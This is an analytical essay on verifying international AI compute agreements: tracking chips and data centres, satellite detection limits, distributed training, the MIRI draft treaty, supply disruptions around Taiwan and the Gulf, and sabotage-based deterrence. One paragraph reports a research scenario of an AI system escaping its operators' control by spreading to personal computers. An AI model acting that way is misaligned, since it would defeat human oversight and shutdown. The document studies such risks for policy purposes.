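In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from the principle that someone must monitor any computing capacity large enough to be used to break the agreement. They call the monitored chips and sites the control regime and divide monitoring into three problems. Each problem mainly concerns either the chip plant or the data centre.

| Problem | What success means | Where the checks take place |
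|---|---|---|
| Keeping new chips inside the regime | Every new chip that could contribute to a violation goes to a monitored site | Wafer plants, memory plants and packaging lines, then the journey to the site |
| Finding existing hidden chips | No unknown site is large enough to break the agreement | Data centres, with help from sales records |
| Preventing misuse of monitored chips | No monitored site breaks the agreement | Data centres |

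Effective monitoring of chip plants makes the search for hidden chips much easier. If no new chips go missing, the hidden stock cannot grow after the agreement starts, and it slowly shrinks as chips wear out. If chips keep leaking out of the supply chain, the search has to continue indefinitely.

Inspectors have a crude remedy for misuse of monitored chips. If they cannot tell what the chips in a known building are doing, they can insist that the operator turn them off. They have no equivalent remedy for chips in a building that nobody has found.

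Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focus on the misuse of monitored chips. They cover hidden chips in less detail, although Koopmanschap and Barten expect checks for hidden chips to fail first.

### Whether to track chips or data centres

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give three arguments for tracking chips before data centres.

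Small sites are hard to find. If a banned training run needs 100,000 H100s, a state could spread them over 20 sites of 5,000 each. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such a site draws about 6 MW, about as much as 5,500 American homes. They cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, so a 6 MW site would hardly stand out. Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year. At that rate, the same computing capacity would need only 2.3 MW after two years.

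This argument holds only if the state already has 100,000 chips that nobody is tracking and training works well across 20 sites. Today's largest data centres are easy to find partly because their owners have no reason to split them up, but a ban would give them one.

**Chips are closer than data centres to what the agreement regulates.** A list of all medium and large data centres would include many without AI chips, and some that run a government's classified networks. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data centre power went to work other than AI. That share has probably fallen during the building boom, but inspectors working from this list would still waste visits and cause needless disputes over military sites.

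A limit on training restricts how chips are used, which chip plants' records do not show. Inspectors are right to look for chips, but they still have to check at the data centre what the chips are being used for.

Fewer than 20 chip plants matter for checking compliance. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants making chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. Scher and colleagues think that only two or three plants use the TSMC process behind most AI chips. By comparison, Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW.

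Chip counts can be inaccurate even when there are only a few plants. If world sales reach about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, a loss of 0.1% would be 33,000. One cluster of that size could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks. A manufacturer may also not know whom it is supplying, as when TSMC made nearly three million dies that ended up with Huawei. Inspectors who followed each die through packaging to its data centre would have had a better chance of noticing the diversion.

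Some chip plants are in China, where American inspectors would need permission to enter. Monitoring plants also does not cover the chips already sold, which amounted to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that states should monitor both chips and data centres, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable. For domestic regulation, where the likely violator is a company, they think focusing on data centres may be enough.

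### What searches can find

Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Below that size, the chance of detection drops sharply. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's power figures, 10 MW can run about 6,900 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 12,100 H100s.

The reason is cooling. A 10 MW site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which are rare on a building that small. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket.

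The 10 MW figure is based on a single public study with a small sample. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built software to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller sites, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real detection limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

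Electricity records can help if the utility cooperates. A utility can easily see a steady load of 10 MW, but bitcoin mines, paper mills and chemical plants have similar loads. A load of 0.1 MW, enough for roughly 100 H100-equivalents, looks like that of millions of ordinary businesses.

Sales records identify owners better than locations. Epoch AI's data cover 20.2 million chips, counted in H100-equivalents, of which 15.7 million could be traced to a named company. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million attributed only to China and 3.36 million with a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of these, leaving around a million untraced. That is 5% of the total, but nearly as much computing power as Anthropic was using for all its work at the end of 2025.

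More effort would probably improve these results. Koopmanschap and Barten used a version of Epoch AI's site list that covered 15% of the world's chips, and by September 2026 the list covered 44%.

All these limits apply only if nobody is hiding a site. Concealment makes detection less reliable at every size. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be hard to hide. They say their estimates for concealed sites are very uncertain.

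Whether satellites are useful therefore depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Four of the eight proposals limit training computation: one to 10^24 operations, one to 10^25 and two to 10^27. The table shows the smallest single site that could reach each limit in 90 days. It assumes 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, as Scher and colleagues do, and 1,453 watts per H100.

| Ceiling (operations) | H100s needed | Power | Could satellites reliably find the site? |
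|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 130 | 0.2 MW | No |
| 10^25 | 1,300 | 1.9 MW | No |
| 10^26 | 13,000 | 19 MW | Yes, unless the state conceals it |
| 10^27 | 130,000 | 190 MW | Yes, and concealment would be difficult |

### Why plant controls hold out longer

The compute needed for a violation will probably fall. Researchers estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train today would take about 1,100 in two years. Chips also do 1.6 times as much work per watt with each passing year, so the power needed falls nearly fivefold a year. A violation that needs a 100 MW site today would need less than 10 MW after about 18 months. An agreement could slow both trends by restricting research, as the MIRI draft would.

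As the data centres needed for advanced AI get smaller, they look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more such buildings to confuse them with. Inspectors' work at chip plants hardly changes, because a chip goes through the same lithography and packaging whether it will join a cluster of 100,000 or one of 100, and they can count it either way. At monitored data centres, lowering the limit means more chips to watch and higher costs, but inspectors still know where the chips are.

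Koopmanschap and Barten expect plant controls to weaken once a violation requires so few chips, or such simple ones, that a state could make them in a secret plant. They consider a secret plant for frontier AI chips infeasible today and for the next few years. Even once feasible, such a plant would be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied, so the search for data centres would fail first. Tracking chipmaking machines as well as chips would gain more time.

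They also argue that chip tracking does not stop working at any particular cluster size, although stealing enough chips becomes easier as the number needed falls. This seems too optimistic if the ceiling is very low. A cluster of 130 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in 90 days. That is about four of every million H100-equivalents likely to be sold in 2026, and few inventories of any product are accurate enough to detect so small a loss.

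Plant controls would also fail if the ordinary graphics cards that shops sell to millions of people became good enough for advanced AI. Koopmanschap and Barten leave these cards out of their analysis. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. This is one of their reasons for wanting to restrict research into better algorithms.

An agreement to stop making AI chips would be easier to check than one to track them. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, note that rivals can confirm from satellite images and electricity use that a plant is idle. But such an agreement would leave all existing chips in use.

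### Registries, location reports and inspections

A chip registry gives every AI chip an identity and records its owner, movements and destruction. Ansari compares it to the accounts inspectors keep of nuclear material. A registry needs little new technology, but it shows only where a chip is supposed to be.

Location reporting checks whether a chip is where it is supposed to be. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay shows the maximum distance between the chip and the server. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The main weakness is that anyone who extracted the key could make another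 device reply in the chip's place.

The Chip Security Act would have the US Commerce Department require location checks for advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) argues that tracking is not feasible at scale, would give attackers a new target, and would burden honest companies more than smugglers. Hoefer adds that senders can easily route a location signal through other networks. Such rerouting matters less when the server measures delay, since a detour makes a chip seem farther away rather than closer.

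Hoefer also objects that a chip's location does not show who is using it, and this objection is harder to answer. A chip in Singapore may be serving an American company or a customer with ties to China. Under an agreement between states, inspectors at the site would have to find out which. A state could also refuse to install the reporting software on chips it already has.

On-chip mechanisms would count a chip's operations or stop the chip when its licence expires. One design spreads 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Another design, FlexHEG, puts a separate processor in a sealed case with the AI chip. The processor would monitor the data going in and out, and erase its secrets if someone opened the case.

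Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, plus four years until enough chips have them, so an agreement could rely on them in five and a half to eight years. Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic in November 2024, when they thought engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Seventeen months later, Ansari found that it still needed research.

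Physical inspection is slower and more intrusive, but it is ready now. Inspectors can count chips, attach seals and install cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals to monitor nuclear material. Inspectors would also have to test machines, in case some are dummies.

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale: deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), needing research, and speculative. Barnett and colleagues rate measures "high" if there is no technological obstacle, "medium" if they need significant effort, and "low" if there is no working prototype.

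| Measure | Where it applies | Ansari, April 2026 | Barnett and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry and shipment tracking | From plant to data centre | Near-term | High |
| Location reporting | Data centre | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant versions need research | Low |
| On-chip metering and limits | Added at the plant, used at the data centre | Needs research | Low |
| Data centre inspections | Data centre | Deployable now | High |
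| Chip plant inspections | Plant | Deployable now; full production controls near-term | Medium |
| Watching for new plants | Plant | Deployable now | High |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least developed. Like nuclear seals, they may only need to reveal tampering, not prevent it, because a state caught tampering would face consequences. Until on-chip mechanisms are ready, states could serve much of the same purpose by giving each other access to their buildings. Such access exposes commercial and military secrets, so better technology would make an agreement easier to accept.

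### Telling training from other work

Inspectors inside a data centre still have to find out whether its chips are training a forbidden model. The software that identified AI workloads with 95% accuracy did so when nobody was trying to fool it, and Ansari found no systematic test against deliberate disguise. In newer work described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari built software that recognises training from a chip's power and memory use, and they describe a way to make it detect disguised training too.

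Another approach is to restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group but very slow links to the outside. During ordinary training, chips constantly exchange gradients, the corrections to a model's weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, one set of gradients at 16 bits each takes 140 gigabytes, while a word of an answer takes only a few bytes. A slow link can therefore carry answers to users but not ordinary training traffic. This approach would need little new technology, though training methods that communicate less would weaken it.

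Inspectors could also check an operator's account of its work by repeating a sample of it. The results used to match only approximately, because the same calculation can come out slightly differently on different machines. A cheat could hide information in those differences. Cankaya showed in 2026 that inspectors who know the details of the original setup can reproduce a model's answers exactly, even on different hardware. In another paper that MIRI summarises, Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that makes a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a site. Inspectors could later check the operator's records against the fingerprints without having seen the data.

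### Training spread over many sites

Better training methods are making it easier to train a model on chips in different places. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish distributed training, which uses several clusters, from decentralised training, which uses computers contributed by many volunteers. They warn that both make training harder to detect and shut down.

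Communication used to be the main obstacle to training a model across many sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 by ordinary methods over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years. With a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model and exchanges results only occasionally. Its developers found that sites could go 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, cutting data traffic by a factor of 500. The loss grows with the number of sites. Using eight sites instead of one is like losing a third of the compute, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute for the same result.

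Distributed training improved in 2026. In March, *Covenant-72B* (2026) reported training a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections, with anyone free to contribute computers. The model was competitive with older models of similar size trained in single clusters. In April, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presented a Google DeepMind method for training across distant data centres that needs less bandwidth and tolerates hardware failures better.

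In December 2025 the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth as much compute as those for the largest models. Their compute had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, but Epoch AI doubts that these projects will catch up this decade because they would struggle to collect enough chips. But these runs had already used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, at least six times the level at which the MIRI draft would require approval.

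Epoch AI's doubts are about start-ups and volunteers. A state already has chips and could connect a few medium-sized sites instead of thousands of homes, so the thousandfold gap should give a rival government little reassurance.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines whether developers could train a leading model on clusters too small to require registration. Its simulation suggests that they could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold. According to MIRI, less than $4 billion of hardware distributed this way would be enough for 10^26 operations. At a single site, 13,000 H100s could do the same in 90 days and would cost about $400 million at 2025 prices. Distributing the run could cost up to ten times as much, which would deter most companies but not necessarily a government. The simulation extrapolates from much smaller experiments,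 and nobody has publicly trained a leading model this way.

Distributed training does not increase the number of chips available. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* makes this point about Europe, whose roughly 123,000 H100-equivalents are spread over clusters that are mostly too small for frontier work alone. Limits on the size of a site achieve little if distributed training lets 20 sites work as one. A count of a state's chips is still valid however the chips are divided among sites, so distributed training strengthens the case for tracking chips.

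Spreading illegal training across many small sites also increases the number of people who could reveal it. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an illegal network of very small clusters would probably need tens of thousands of them, each with technicians to install and maintain it. Suppose each site has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposure in a year, independent of the others. Then 10,000 sites have less than a 0.01% chance of all staying secret that year, while 20 sites have a 98% chance. Whistleblowers are therefore better protection against thousands of tiny sites than against a few medium-sized ones, for which states would have to rely mostly on chip records and inspections.

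### How the MIRI draft would work

Scher and colleagues combine controls on plants and data centres in one agreement. The agreement bans training above 10^24 operations and requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Developers could still run older models, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

Under MIRI's proposed agreement, any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. In April 2026, in response to Rahman's work, MIRI added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that with this limit, secret training on unregistered clusters would cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many clusters.

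A new chip would pass through the regime as follows:

1. Monitors follow production at the memory plant, the wafer plant and the packaging line. A plant that they cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips.
2. The coalition's technical body approves and tracks the sale. It would normally allow sales to members and refuse sales to anyone else.
3. The chip goes to a declared data centre. The member state enters its location, type and serial number in a register, which it updates at least every 90 days.
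4. Inspectors monitor its use, with the help of cameras, power and network measurements, and repeated calculations. If they cannot rule out forbidden training, the operator has to turn the chip off.
5. The owner gives 14 days' notice before moving the chip. A broken chip counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction.

The rules for chipmaking machines are stricter than those for chips. The United States and China must both approve even sales between members, because a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. The two governments could also cap world production of AI chips to prevent any member from stockpiling them.

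Existing chips have no such trail, so member states would have to find them. The draft starts with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could be used to break the rules most quickly.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Target for registering such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
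| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Each target roughly matches the time a cluster of that size would need to complete a banned run. That leaves almost no room for delay, and two unregistered clusters working together would need only about half the time. Satellites would be of little use for finding clusters below 10,000 H100-equivalents, so most of the search would depend on sales records, inspections and informants. The draft's main text is stricter than this timetable, requiring a full register within 120 days. States might therefore spend much of the first two years accusing each other over omissions that are honest mistakes.

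The draft lets each side use its own satellites and spies, and forbids the other to interfere with them. It also allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites if an Executive Council approves them. At first, only the United States and China would be on the council, and its decisions require consensus. Read literally, this would let either country block an inspection of its own sites. A refusal would warn the other side but not reveal what was in the building.

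Taiwan would not be on the council, although it has the most important chip plants. Scher and colleagues suggest using nuclear inspections as a model. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. China would have to accept a similar arrangement for chips, and Taiwan would have to open its most valuable factories to inspectors who answer partly to Beijing.

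Scher and colleagues thought their draft agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but that the political will was missing. They also assumed it was safe to keep running the models of August 2025, because those models could not do enough AI research by themselves to be dangerous. Models have improved a great deal since then and now do a growing share of AI research, so an agreement signed today would probably have to restrict some inference as well as training. Scher and colleagues warn that restrictions on inference are much harder to check, because inspectors would need to know what the models are working on.

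## When production or operation stops: ordered halts, blockade and attack

After switching off a data centre, its operator can usually have it running again within days. A chip plant can take weeks to restart, even if nothing is broken, and either may take far longer after a missile strike or a serious earthquake. A plant's slow restart is the main problem after an attack or a blockade, but it is useful in an agreed halt, because a state that wanted to cheat could not resume production quickly.

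### Stopping a chip plant on purpose

A wafer spends about three months in a leading plant and goes through more than a thousand steps. To halt production in an orderly way, the staff start no new wafers, bring those already in the machines to a safe point and put the machines on standby. They keep the air filters, pumps and chillers running, because dust and damp would spoil the clean rooms.

Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, had to shut down at short notice in February 2021, when the city's utility ordered large users to stop operating during a winter storm. Power returned within days, but output did not recover to near normal until the end of March, about six weeks after the shutdown. Samsung estimated the loss at about 71,000 wafers.

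Satellite images and electricity records can confirm that a plant is idle, but they are less useful for checking a partial halt. A plant on standby may still draw around half its usual power, and one that has switched from AI chips to phone chips looks the same from outside. Inspectors have to enter a plant to confirm that it makes only authorised designs, and Barnett and colleagues rate such inspections as less ready than checks on a complete shutdown. Yet governments would probably prefer a partial halt, so that production of phones and other goods could continue. Halting only the packaging lines would allow this, but packaging needs no EUV machines, so a state could more easily build a secret packaging line.

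In 2025, Barnett and colleagues also outlined a worldwide moratorium on making AI chips. They thought this feasible because chip plants are expensive, large and fragile, and thought one state might even impose it alone as a last resort. They argued that, if it started early enough, it might delay dangerous AI by decades without any control over existing chips. At the sales growth assumed earlier, the world's stock of compute will have grown about eightfold between the end of 2024 and the end of 2026, so a moratorium that began now would leave much more compute in use than one that began in 2025.

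### Powering down a data centre

An operator with time to prepare has each training job save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights and the state of its training, then shuts down the servers and finally the cooling. Developers save checkpoints regularly anyway, because hardware often fails. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, but still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. If a run on 100,000 chips saves a checkpoint every hour, a sudden power cut destroys at most 100,000 chip-hours of work, worth about $200,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

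Switching off many large sites at once could harm the electricity grid. In July 2024 about 60 data centres in northern Virginia moved to backup power after a fault on a transmission line, and the grid suddenly lost 1,500 MW of demand. A government that ordered a national halt would need to stagger the shutdowns.

Outsiders can check that a data centre's cooling has stopped or that its meter shows almost no load. But an idle site can restart within hours, so they have to keep checking or seal the power supply. How often they need to check depends on what they want to prevent. A cluster of 130,000 H100s would need about 90 days to perform 10^27 operations, so outsiders who checked weekly would detect a restarted training run of that size before it was a tenth complete. If the danger comes from running an existing model, even an hour of operation could matter.

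Barnett and colleagues separately consider an emergency in which an AI system is acting outside its operators' control. The authorities would first have to find the machines it runs on, for example from its internet address. Shutting it down would be fairly simple if it had stayed in data centres, but the researchers are not sure that anyone could stop it if it had spread to personal computers. They suggest research into cutting off parts of the power grid and into weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, both of which would also hit hospitals and water pumps.

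### A test of Taiwan's supplies

Taiwan produces about 4% of the energy it uses, according to CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan's Unique Energy Security Challenge*. TSMC uses 9% of the island's electricity, and CSIS expects that share to reach 15% around 2030.

| Supply | Importance | Stock in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 48% of electricity | 11–12 days |
| Coal | 35% of electricity | About 40 days |
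| Crude oil | Petroleum products meet 47% of final energy needs | About 140 days |
| Helium | Cools equipment and reveals leaks in chip plants | No national stockpile |

During the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began in February 2026, Iran largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which ships carry gas and helium from Qatar. Qatar had supplied 34% of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas and 86% of its helium in 2025, according to *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026). Strikes on the Ras Laffan complex also cut Qatar's gas export capacity by about 17%, and the state energy company expected repairs to take three to five years.

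Taiwan's chip plants kept running. Suppliers redirected gas cargoes to Taiwan, including some meant for Japan and South Korea, and the state gas importer faced about $6.5 billion in extra oil and gas costs by the middle of the year. TSMC had expanded helium recycling after earlier shortages and could recover up to 80–90% of the helium it used. Helium also came from the United States and Canada, in some cases at nearly double the old price. Smaller chipmakers without recycling suffered more, but TSMC reported no significant impact by April and took a record share of the foundry market in the second quarter.

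A Chinese blockade would be much worse, because redirected ships would not arrive either. Taiwan's gas would run out after about 12 days, and the island would then lose nearly half its electricity. The government could give chip plants priority, but TSMC's usual consumption would then take about 17% of the remaining supply. Even with priority, a single flicker in an overloaded grid can ruin wafers. A Taiwanese public think tank estimates that the island could last more than 40 days without imports by using all its stocks and renewable energy. CSIS warns that China could also attack the stocks.

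### What would be left without Taiwan

Deliveries would continue for about 16 weeks after an ordered halt to wafer production, but a blockade or war could stop packaging and exports immediately. Sales in 2026 will likely be 33 million H100-equivalents, so 16 weeks of production is about 10 million. In that case, most of the 10 million would be stuck in Taiwan, and customers elsewhere would have only the chips that had already reached server makers and warehouses.

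TSMC's main plants abroad are in Arizona, where it is investing $265 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026). The first plant began making 4-nanometre chips in volume in late 2024 and was originally planned for 20,000 wafers a month. At that volume, if it made only AI chips and got 40 good large dies from each wafer, it could supply 400,000 two-die chips a month, or about 12 million H100-equivalents a year. That is more than a third of likely world sales in 2026.

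Those dies would still need packaging, and TSMC's CoWoS lines are in Taiwan. The packaging company Amkor is building a plant in Arizona but does not plan to start production until 2028. Losing Taiwan would therefore at first affect the supply of AI chips mainly through packaging, even if the United States had plenty of wafers.

Japan and South Korea could replace only part of the loss. TSMC's first Japanese plant makes chips at 12 nanometres and above, while the Japanese start-up Rapidus plans to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips from 2027. South Korea has Samsung's advanced foundry and most of the world's HBM production. But it relies on imported fuel and materials, and Global Taiwan Institute (2026) found that the Hormuz crisis posed a more immediate threat of helium and bromine shortages to South Korea than to Taiwan. A war over Taiwan could also disrupt Korean shipping.

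Recovery time depends on the damage. After a strong earthquake off Taiwan's east coast in April 2024, TSMC, whose main plants are on the other side of the island, had more than 70% of its machines working again within ten hours. In 2011, an earthquake badly damaged the Naka plant of Renesas, a Japanese maker of car chips. Production there resumed after almost three months and returned to its former level after about six.

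In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that replacing Taiwan's foundries with capacity elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. The estimate predates the AI boom and may be optimistic. At ASML's 2024 sales rate of 44 EUV machines a year, replacing 150 of them would take more than three years even if no other customer received any. The new plants would also need experienced engineers.

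### The silicon shield

According to the "silicon shield" theory, dependence on Taiwan's chips protects the island in two ways. China needs the chips too, so an attack would damage its own economy. If China attacked anyway, the United States and others would have a strong reason to defend Taiwan. Estimates of a conflict's cost to the world economy run to several trillion dollars.

The Hormuz crisis gives the second part some support. Simorre notes that Japan and South Korea reportedly coordinated the diversion of gas to Taiwan, and that they had an interest in keeping its chip plants running. But giving up a few cargoes is a much smaller sacrifice than going to war.

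In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) argues that protecting TSMC's plants cannot justify American intervention against a nuclear-armed China. Goldstein worries that TSMC's investment in Arizona will draw the United States further into the dispute by giving it a larger economic stake in Taiwan. Others fear instead that the United States will care less about Taiwan once it can make its own chips. In *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (2026), Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, expects the island to remain central, saying that American capacity will not match the 16 plants TSMC plans there.

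The first part of the theory has become weaker for AI chips because US export controls already stop China from buying the best ones. Huawei's planned output for 2026 is about 2% of world sales, but it would be about a fifth of what remained if 90% of the world's production disappeared. A Chinese government that cared mainly about its relative position in AI might therefore see some advantage in the loss of TSMC's plants. China would still lose much of its foreign trade and the ordinary Taiwanese chips that its electronics industry uses, which were worth over $100 billion in 2021.

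China would be very unlikely to capture the plants in working order, because they need foreign parts, chemicals and software, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the EUV machines remotely. Invading for the plants would therefore be pointless, but that doesn't deter a government that wants Taiwan for other reasons. A blockade might also appeal to Beijing because Beijing could lift it after Taiwan made concessions. During the Hormuz crisis, Beijing was already offering secure energy supplies in return for unification.

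### Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres. Drones hit two sites in the UAE directly, and one landed near a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute called it the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. AWS reported damage to buildings and power supplies, plus water damage from putting out fires (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*).

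AWS divides each cloud region into at least three availability zones, groups of data centres far enough apart that a fire or power cut should affect only one. But the zones are within 100 kilometres of each other, so one military campaign can reach them all. The first strikes took two of the UAE's three zones offline. Bahrain lost one zone in March and a second in April, which shut down the whole cloud region.

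The expected recovery time kept getting longer. On 3 March AWS reported progress at the UAE sites. On 30 April it expected repairs to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. On 15 September, 198 days after the first strikes, it announced that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026).

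Iran claimed in July that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain. Altawell (2026), in *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, noted that nobody had independently verified the claim. Amazon's Bahrain region had already been offline since April.

Most customers avoided the worst disruption because they had moved their work elsewhere before Bahrain went offline, as AWS had advised in March. Those who stayed risked being unable to move later. *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), from the database company MongoDB, states that the company's customers' systems in Bahrain could no longer run, be moved or be restored from backups.

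The attack shows that a cloud service can survive the loss of its buildings if it has copies and spare machines elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about frontier AI, because these were general-purpose cloud sites, and in the October 2023 census none of the UAE's cloud regions offered GPUs. An AI developer that lost 300,000 H100-equivalents could copy its weights to another country in hours, but would struggle to rent that many chips while they were scarce.

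### The threat to Stargate UAE

In April Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened the Stargate UAE site in Abu Dhabi, a planned 1 GW cluster in which OpenAI is a partner. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) describes a video threatening the site's "complete and utter annihilation". The threat was conditional on American attacks on Iran's power plants and other civilian infrastructure. Iran was using the data centre as leverage in a wider war and made no demand about AI.

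The video included a map that placed the cluster near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the location to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times). Reuters' sources said the UAE now plans to spread most of the 5 GW campus over several sites and is considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, and underground or mountain facilities for the most sensitive data. The sources expected the first phase to continue with some extra protection. G42, which leads the project, said work was going as planned.

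Investors may be more cautious than the builders. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for its expected fifth of the campus. If the UAE does disperse and bury its data centres, they will be harder to see by satellite, and any future inspectors will have more sites to visit.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

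Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states deter each other from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that built a far superior AI first might dominate its rivals, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Its rivals would have reason to stop the project before it succeeded. If every state expected this, none would gain by racing ahead.

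A rival would start with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, the rival could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.

Threats against data centres suit this aim better than threats against chip plants. A project close to success already has its chips, so destroying a plant would come too late. Losing a plant in Taiwan would also hurt companies worldwide, including the attacker's own, while an attack on a data centre can be limited to one project. A data centre can also recover fairly quickly from a cyberattack, which gives both sides a chance to negotiate before the damage becomes permanent.

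The threat works only if rivals can tell when a project has become dangerous. In nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after a visible attack, but under MAIM it has to strike first, based on intelligence about a research project. It might attack a harmless training run or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree on clear warnings and allow some inspection, but rivals need the threats because they lack much of the trust that such an agreement requires.

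Sabotage also has to come before training is complete, because a finished model can be copied to other sites. Even an unfinished run can resume elsewhere from its last checkpoint. If a rival destroys one of a developer's ten equal sites, the developer loses a tenth of its compute and perhaps a few weeks.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence could slow both sides, but raises two longer-term objections. Better algorithms and distributed training may eventually make large data centres unnecessary, which would leave no obvious target. Before then, states may protect their projects so well from hackers and spies that only missiles could stop them. A government would then have to choose between letting its rival finish and risking nuclear war. The UAE's plans support the second objection, since a threat against one data centre has encouraged the government to protect its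 sites better.

Defenders of MAIM can reply that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so agreed rules would be safer than improvisation. But governments also want to protect their own AI projects from sabotage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state attacks American AI infrastructure. Under MAIM, Washington would have to leave its most advanced projects open to the same kind of attack, which a government that believes it is ahead would find hard to accept.
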